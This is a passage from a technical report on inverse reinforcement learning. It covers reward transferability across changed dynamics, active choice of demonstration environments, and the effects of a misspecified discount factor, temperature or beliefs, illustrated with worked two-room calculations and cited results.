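| Reward for switching in A | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| Best action with the door jammed | stay | switch |
| Loss from planning with the other reward | 13.9 | 76.1 |

In the original building, the reward of 8.39 for leaving A compensated the agent for giving up a room worth 10. With the door jammed, the agent receives the 8.39 at every step without giving anything up. The learner could not predict this loss from any number of demonstrations in the original building.

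### Two experts who are almost alike

In principle, watching a second expert under different dynamics removes this ambiguity if the rank condition described earlier holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition is not enough when the learner has a finite number of demonstrations.

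In their example, the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in the first expert's environment, while in the second expert's environment one action in the unrewarded state slightly changes the chance of moving to the rewarded state. Both experts act almost at random, so the true reward with its sign reversed fits their behavior almost perfectly. The rank condition still holds, however small that action's effect is.

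In a third environment, an agent in the unrewarded state can stay there or move permanently to the rewarded state. A learner who plans with the reversed reward usually stays, and loses about 4.81 out of a best possible regularised return of 16.2. (The second figure is an own calculation. The paper's formula for this environment places the choice in the rewarded state, but the figure of 4.81 fits only the version described here.)

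Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain the failure by bounding the regularised loss from both sides:

(σ/2) × distance² ≤ loss ≤ distance²/(2η).

The distance is between the estimated and true rewards, after removing the best shaping term for the given environment. The positive constants σ and η depend on the problem. If the experts are nearly optimal under the estimated reward, the lower bound implies that this reward is close to the true one after removing shaping terms for the experts' environments. But the loss in a new environment depends on the distance after removing that environment's shaping terms, and this distance can be much larger.

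The shaping terms for each environment form a subspace of reward space. Any two of these subspaces share the constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is always zero. The next angle, α, measures how close they come to sharing another direction. It is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. If both experts lose at most ε̂ under the estimated reward, the learner's loss under any new dynamics is at most

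ε̂ / [ησ sin²(α/2)].

We can picture the rewards that fit each expert as a band around the true reward. When two bands cross at a narrow angle, their overlap is long and thin, so a reward can fit both experts and still be far from the true one.

In the two-room example, suppose the second expert acts in a building where the door from A always jams. The angle α is then about 32 degrees. If the door jams only one time in ten, the rank condition still holds, but α is about 2 degrees and the factor 1/sin²(α/2) is about 250 times larger (own calculation).

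The guarantee is too weak to use directly in planning an experiment. For two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of size up to 1 and a temperature of 1, the constant contains a factor of about 2 × 10¹² (own calculation from the published formula). The theory also requires a minimum probability of visiting each state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

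Another test of the idea used a grid with wind and two experts who faced different wind directions. Stronger wind made the two environments less alike and increased α. As the theory predicts, the recovered reward was then closer to the true reward and worked better under a third wind direction and when the effects of the actions were rearranged.

### Small changes in the dynamics

A reward from a single expert can still be useful if the new environment is similar enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by

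(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²α_max),

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class and α_max is the largest angle between the two environments' shaping subspaces. More demonstrations reduce the first term inside the maximum but not the second. The second term shrinks as the new dynamics approach the old ones.

This is consistent with the result that a reward learned under one set of dynamics may fail under nearly identical dynamics, because here D limits how far a rival reward can be from the truth. Suppose the door from A jams one time in ten. With the rival reward that has V(A) = 10, always staying in A is still the best plan. A rival reward with V(A) = 100 fits the original expert just as well, but the best plan is now to switch at every step, which gives a return of 138 compared with 98 for staying (own calculation). Without a limit on the size of the reward, an arbitrarily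 small change in the door could have the same effect.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the learner can choose the environment for each demonstration, it can look for the directions in which its estimate is still poor. Villin and colleagues assume linear rewards and a softmax expert with a known temperature. Their method, described earlier, cycles through the available environments before choosing among them.

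After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest regularised loss in any of the available environments is, with high probability, at most of order

d* d_U/(nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of weight directions that at least one available environment can reveal, and d* is an effective dimension like the one for a single environment. The bound requires that the first phase takes at most half of the rounds and that m is not too large. It does not contain the number of environments, which affects only the length of the first phase. For a learner who keeps cycling through the environments, their analysis gives a bound that grows with the number of environments.

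This rate is also faster than the one in the 2024 analysis. There, the number of demonstrations needed for an expert loss of ε̂ is proportional to 1/ε̂², so halving the guaranteed loss in a new environment takes four times as much data, compared with only about twice as much here. Villin and colleagues also do not assume that every state has a minimum probability of being visited.

For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that no amount of data reduces. It measures how much the new environment depends on weight directions that none of the available environments reveal. If there are no such directions, the term is zero.

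Villin and colleagues compared several methods on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments. In one kind of training set, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree, while in the other, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table shows each method's largest loss over 1,000 new environments.

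| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after cycling | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from watching the expert in more than one environment. The choice of environment matters more in the second column, where cycling wastes demonstrations on environments that give nearly the same information. In a separate test with 100 mazes, actively choosing environments from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100.

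The method often chose mazes that the expert could not solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a softmax expert wanders at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the squares it can reach. The version without the initial cycling phase did best in these tests, although the proof requires that phase. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the features were known.

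### Planning for a known new environment

Sometimes the learner has recorded transitions from the environment where it will use the reward, but no expert to observe there. Hao and colleagues analyse this case for both methods described earlier: estimating the reward before planning, and solving the two problems together.

For finite function classes, the squared error in the new environment's action values is at most a term of order 1/√n₁ plus a term of order 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of transitions recorded in the old and new environments. The loss in regularised return is at most a constant times the square root of this bound. The bound on the loss therefore shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many transitions from both environments (own calculation). The constant is larger when the new environment's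 optimal policy takes some actions very rarely or reaches states that the recordings seldom include.

The experiment used a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatments. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment. The following comparison used a temperature of 0.05 in the new environment.

| | Reward first, then planning | Both together |
|---|---|---|
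| Mean squared error in action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Mean squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Loss in regularised return | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Solving the problems together made the value estimates much more accurate but reduced the loss by only about 2 per cent. A planner needs to rank the actions in each state correctly, and large errors in the action values often leave the ranking unchanged. The better estimates would matter more to someone predicting how well a treatment policy would work.

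Both methods use an anchor, here a known reward for giving no treatment, and as with GenPQR, the guarantees do not cover the loss from a wrong anchor. Suppose the true reward in the two rooms is the one with V(A) = 10, but the learner assumes that staying always earns 0. Either method then converges to a reward of −5.62 for switching in A. With the door jammed, a planner who maximises this reward stays in A and loses 76.1, however many transitions the learner has recorded in either building.

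## What is recovered when the model of the expert is wrong

Besides an anchor, the observer has to assume a class of reward functions, a discount factor, the expert's beliefs about where actions lead, and a rule that turns values into choices. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the model is misspecified, and more demonstrations do not fix it because the estimate converges to the wrong answer.

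### Converging to the best fit

The fast-rate theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour does not require any weight vector to reproduce the expert. With a wrong model, the squared error around the best-fitting vector θ* still shrinks as 1/n. The fitted policy's divergence from the expert, up to constants, is at most

KL(expert, policy for θ*) + a term of order 1/n.

More data remove only the second term. The first is zero if the model can reproduce the expert's behaviour.

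In the two-room example, an observer who assumes that the reward depends only on the room has such a leftover term, because under that assumption the expert must head for A equally often from both rooms. If the demonstrations start in A, the best-fitting probability of heading for A is 0.73, which implies that the reward in A is 1.08 higher than in B. The leftover divergence is 0.39 per demonstration. If the demonstrations start in B, the same expert visits B more often, the best-fitting probability falls to 0.68, and the estimated reward difference falls to 0.86 (own calculation). Two observers with unlimited data would thus estimate different preferences for the same expert, each with a negligible standard error.

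Comparing the two rooms reveals this mistake, because the model predicts that the expert heads for A 73 per cent of the time in both, while the expert actually does so 80 per cent of the time in one and 50 per cent in the other. But a wrong assumption about how the expert chooses may produce no such mismatch between prediction and behaviour.

### A wrong discount factor

Suppose the expert in the two rooms ignores the future, so its true discount factor is 0, and staying earns 0 in both rooms. The log-odds of switching then equal the immediate reward for switching, which is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 in A and 0 in B. The table shows what an observer would infer from the same choice probabilities under other assumptions, using the correct anchor in every case (own calculation).

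| Assumed expert | Reward for switching in A | Reward for switching in B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, γ = 0 (correct) | −1.39 | 0 |
| Softmax, γ = 0.5 | −1.86 | 0.47 |
| Softmax, γ = 0.9 | −5.62 | 4.23 |
| Softmax, γ = 0.99 | −47.9 | 46.5 |
| Plans with γ = 0.9 but slips when acting | −1.39 | 0 |

Every row fits the demonstrations perfectly, so neither the likelihood nor a test on new demonstrations from the same rooms can choose between them.

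The large numbers come from the entropy bonus, which a softmax expert earns by varying its choices. This expert varies them more in B. If staying earns nothing and γ is 0.9, B is worth 6.93 under the model and A only 2.23. The model can then account for how rarely the expert moves from A to B only with a large penalty for leaving A. The last row uses the model behind Bayesian IRL, in which the expert does not anticipate its own randomness and so gains nothing from it.

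A wrong discount factor can also reverse a preference. If the short-sighted expert stayed in B with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, its true reward for switching from B would be −0.41, but an observer who assumed γ = 0.9 would infer 2.18. A planner using that estimate would leave B at once. If switching stopped working, the planner would keep trying it and receive a true reward of −0.41 at every step (own calculation).

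### An unknown temperature

A wrong temperature does much less damage, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. An observer who assumes β = 2 when it is actually 1 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, apart from potential shaping. Doubling all rewards doubles all returns, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The scale matters when someone combines the estimate with a reward in fixed units, such as money. In the two rooms at γ = 0.9, a round trip from A to B and back earns 1.81 less than staying in A for two steps if β is 1, and 3.62 less if β is 2. A payment of 3 for each departure from A would therefore make the trip worthwhile for a reward-maximising planner if β is 1, but not if β is 2 (own calculation).

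### Which mistakes a method tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors of this kind are harmless when data are unlimited. They treat a behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward into a policy, while the expert follows another function g. The observer sees g(R), where R is the true reward, and infers a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The model is robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R. They consider two kinds of equivalence: having the same optimal policies and, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order. They also require that f can produce every policy g produces, and that an observer using f recovers an equivalent reward when the expert does follow f.

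Their main positive theorem concerns the class F of functions that give every action a positive probability and, in each state, give the highest probability to exactly the optimal actions. Suppose f belongs to F and can produce every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Then f tolerates g, meaning that it preserves the optimal policies, if and only if g also belongs to F and differs from f.

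The Bayesian IRL model satisfies the condition on f, so it finds the right optimal policies even if the expert's mistakes do not follow a softmax, provided that the expert still chooses the best action most often. An expert who has two actions and picks the better one 60 per cent of the time, however much better it is, meets this requirement.

This report's softmax expert is outside F, because the value it places on variety can make it favour an inferior action. When switching earns −5.62 in A and 4.23 in B, moving from B to A immediately is worth 0.42 more than moving one step later, yet in B the expert chooses each action half the time. An observer using the Bayesian IRL model would infer that switching in B earns 0. A planner with that estimate might stay in B forever and forgo the 4.23 (own calculation).

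If the observer instead uses the softmax model with the soft Bellman equation, a wrong temperature is the only mistake that is sure to preserve the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate derive this from a general lemma, which states that a model f is robust to exactly those experts who act as f predicts under an equivalent reward. For rewards of the form r(s, a), the changes that preserve the ranking are shaping and positive rescaling. Shaping does not affect a softmax expert, and rescaling has the same effect as changing the temperature. The temperature may depend on the reward, but it must be the same throughout the environment. The theorem therefore does not cover an expert who is more careful in some states than in others (own observation).

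The model of an exactly optimal expert tolerates no mistake, which follows almost directly from the definitions (own derivation). If f lists all the optimal actions in each state, two rewards are equivalent exactly when f gives the same list for both. A tolerated g would have to give the same list as f for every reward, so it would be f itself.

### Small mistakes

These results require exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This contradicts their 2022 presumption that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct rankings.

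*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the error in a recovered reward with a distance that runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for opposite rewards. The distance depends on the dynamics and on a discount factor γ₃. Suppose potential shaping never changes the policies a model of the expert produces, and the observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ while the expert uses a different one, γ₂. Then the observer cannot guarantee any error bound below 0.5, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are. This holds for every γ₃ and for all dynamics in which some action affects the next state. A similar theorem covers errors in the transition probabilities.

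The proof uses shaping. If γ₃ differs from γ₂, two possible true rewards can produce the same behaviour even though the distance between them is arbitrarily close to 1. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, and no reward is closer than 0.5 to both. If γ₃ equals γ₂, it differs from γ₁, and the rewards that fit the observer's own model are too far apart.

In the two rooms, suppose the expert discounts at 0.9 and the true reward has V(A) = 100 and V(B) = 0. An observer who assumes 0.89 and plans with it will conclude that staying in A is best, whichever fitting reward they use. But under the true reward, discounted at 0.89, moving to B and staying there earns 92.8, while staying in A earns 88.9. If V(A) is below about 57, staying in A is the best plan under the true reward too. In the earlier table, changing the assumed factor from 0.9 to 0.89 changes the reward for switching in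 A only from −5.62 to −5.19 (own calculation). The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all rewards at once, but errors can still be small when the rewards are known to be moderate.

Another negative theorem shows that no continuous behavioural model is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy, because two nearly indifferent experts can have opposite preferences and still behave almost identically. In a one-step choice between two actions with β = 1, reward differences of 0.01 and −0.01 give probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975 of choosing the first action (own calculation). The theorem has a similar limit, because the proof uses only rewards close to zero. Skalse and Abate point this out and suggest excluding such rewards.

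Restricting the rewards can remove other counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does not necessarily change which policies are optimal.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

One response is to assume less about how the expert chooses. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper bound εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator's shortfall (the incompatibility defined earlier) is within its bound. These conditions are linear, like those for the feasible reward set. To fix the scale of the bounds, they require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and they normalise the discounted visit frequencies to sum to 1.

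In a single choice between two actions that earn 0.6 and 0.4, a demonstrator who picks the better one 80 per cent of the time loses 0.04 on average. If the observer declares a bound of exactly 0.04 on this loss, the first action's recovered reward must lie between 0.475 and 0.6, so the truly better action can appear at most 0.05 worse than the other. A looser bound of 0.2 lets it appear up to 0.25 worse. A bound of 0.02 limits the first action's reward to 0.55, which excludes the true value of 0.6 (own calculation). The central assumption is that the declared bounds do not exclude any reward the observer hopes to recover.

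Under this assumption, Kim and colleagues bound the gap, the most that the truly optimal policy can lose under any reward left in the set. The gap is at most ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε for every weighted average (d, ε) of the demonstrators' visit frequencies and bounds, where d* is the vector of the optimal policy's visit frequencies. In the one-step example, this bound is 0.44, while the actual gap is 0.05. If the optimal policy is unique, no mixture of clearly different policies comes close to d*, so the bound is small only if at least one demonstrator is nearly optimal (own observation).

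A further theorem does not. Consider a reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Suppose there are a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy best, such that

- demonstrator k's loss under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, and
- the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

Under r̃, demonstrator k then trails the policy that is optimal under the true reward by more than εₖ − δ, and that policy trails the best policy under r̃ by more than δ. The demonstrator's total loss therefore exceeds εₖ, which rules out r̃. If every such r̃ has a matching pair, the gap is at most δ. The condition requires nearly tight bounds, and checking it requires knowing the optimal policy under the true reward.

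New demonstrators never enlarge the set. They are certain to shrink it if they spend a share α of their time on state-action pairs nobody has visited before and their bound is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 100 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the bound must be below 0.002 (own calculation), although the average reward is also very small on this scale.

Kim and colleagues construct data sets on which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error while the bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. However, a reward with zero gap can still be useless. A constant reward always remains in the set and makes every policy optimal, so they add rules for choosing a more informative reward. Their method also requires the correct dynamics and discount factor, and knowledge of how bad each demonstrator is.

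### Beliefs and preferences together

The observer can also infer what they would otherwise assume. Rawat and Rust treat the expert's policy as a function of three unknowns: the reward, the discount factor and the expert's beliefs about where actions lead. The observer cannot separate these from choices alone. The two rooms have four rewards, four transition probabilities and one discount factor, but only two choice probabilities.

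Suppose the expert discounts at 0.9 and wrongly believes that switching from A fails half the time. If staying earns 0, the expert's reward for switching in A is −3.50, but an observer who assumes its beliefs are correct infers −5.62 (own calculation). The expert's reluctance to leave A could reflect a dislike of switching or a belief that switching often fails.

Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not solve the problem of a wrong model. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that favours the simplest joint explanation of reward and behaviour always has degenerate solutions available.

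Researchers must therefore know one of the unknowns from another source. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues (2025) estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves. The reward was known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and the researchers also restricted the form the beliefs could take. Economists more often assume rational expectations, meaning that beliefs equal the actual transition probabilities, which can be estimated from recorded transitions. They can then also identify the discount factor by restricting the reward in certain ways or by observing experts with different planning horizons.

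A deadline would expose the wrong discount factor in the two-room example, because choices at the last step depend only on immediate rewards. At that step, a softmax expert with γ = 0.9 and rewards of −5.62 and 4.23 for switching would stay in A with probability 0.996 and in B with probability 0.014. The short-sighted expert and the expert who plans but slips, both with rewards of −1.39 and 0, would still stay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 (own calculation). Their last-step choices would not distinguish these two experts, but confusing them would not harm the reward estimate because their rewards are the same.
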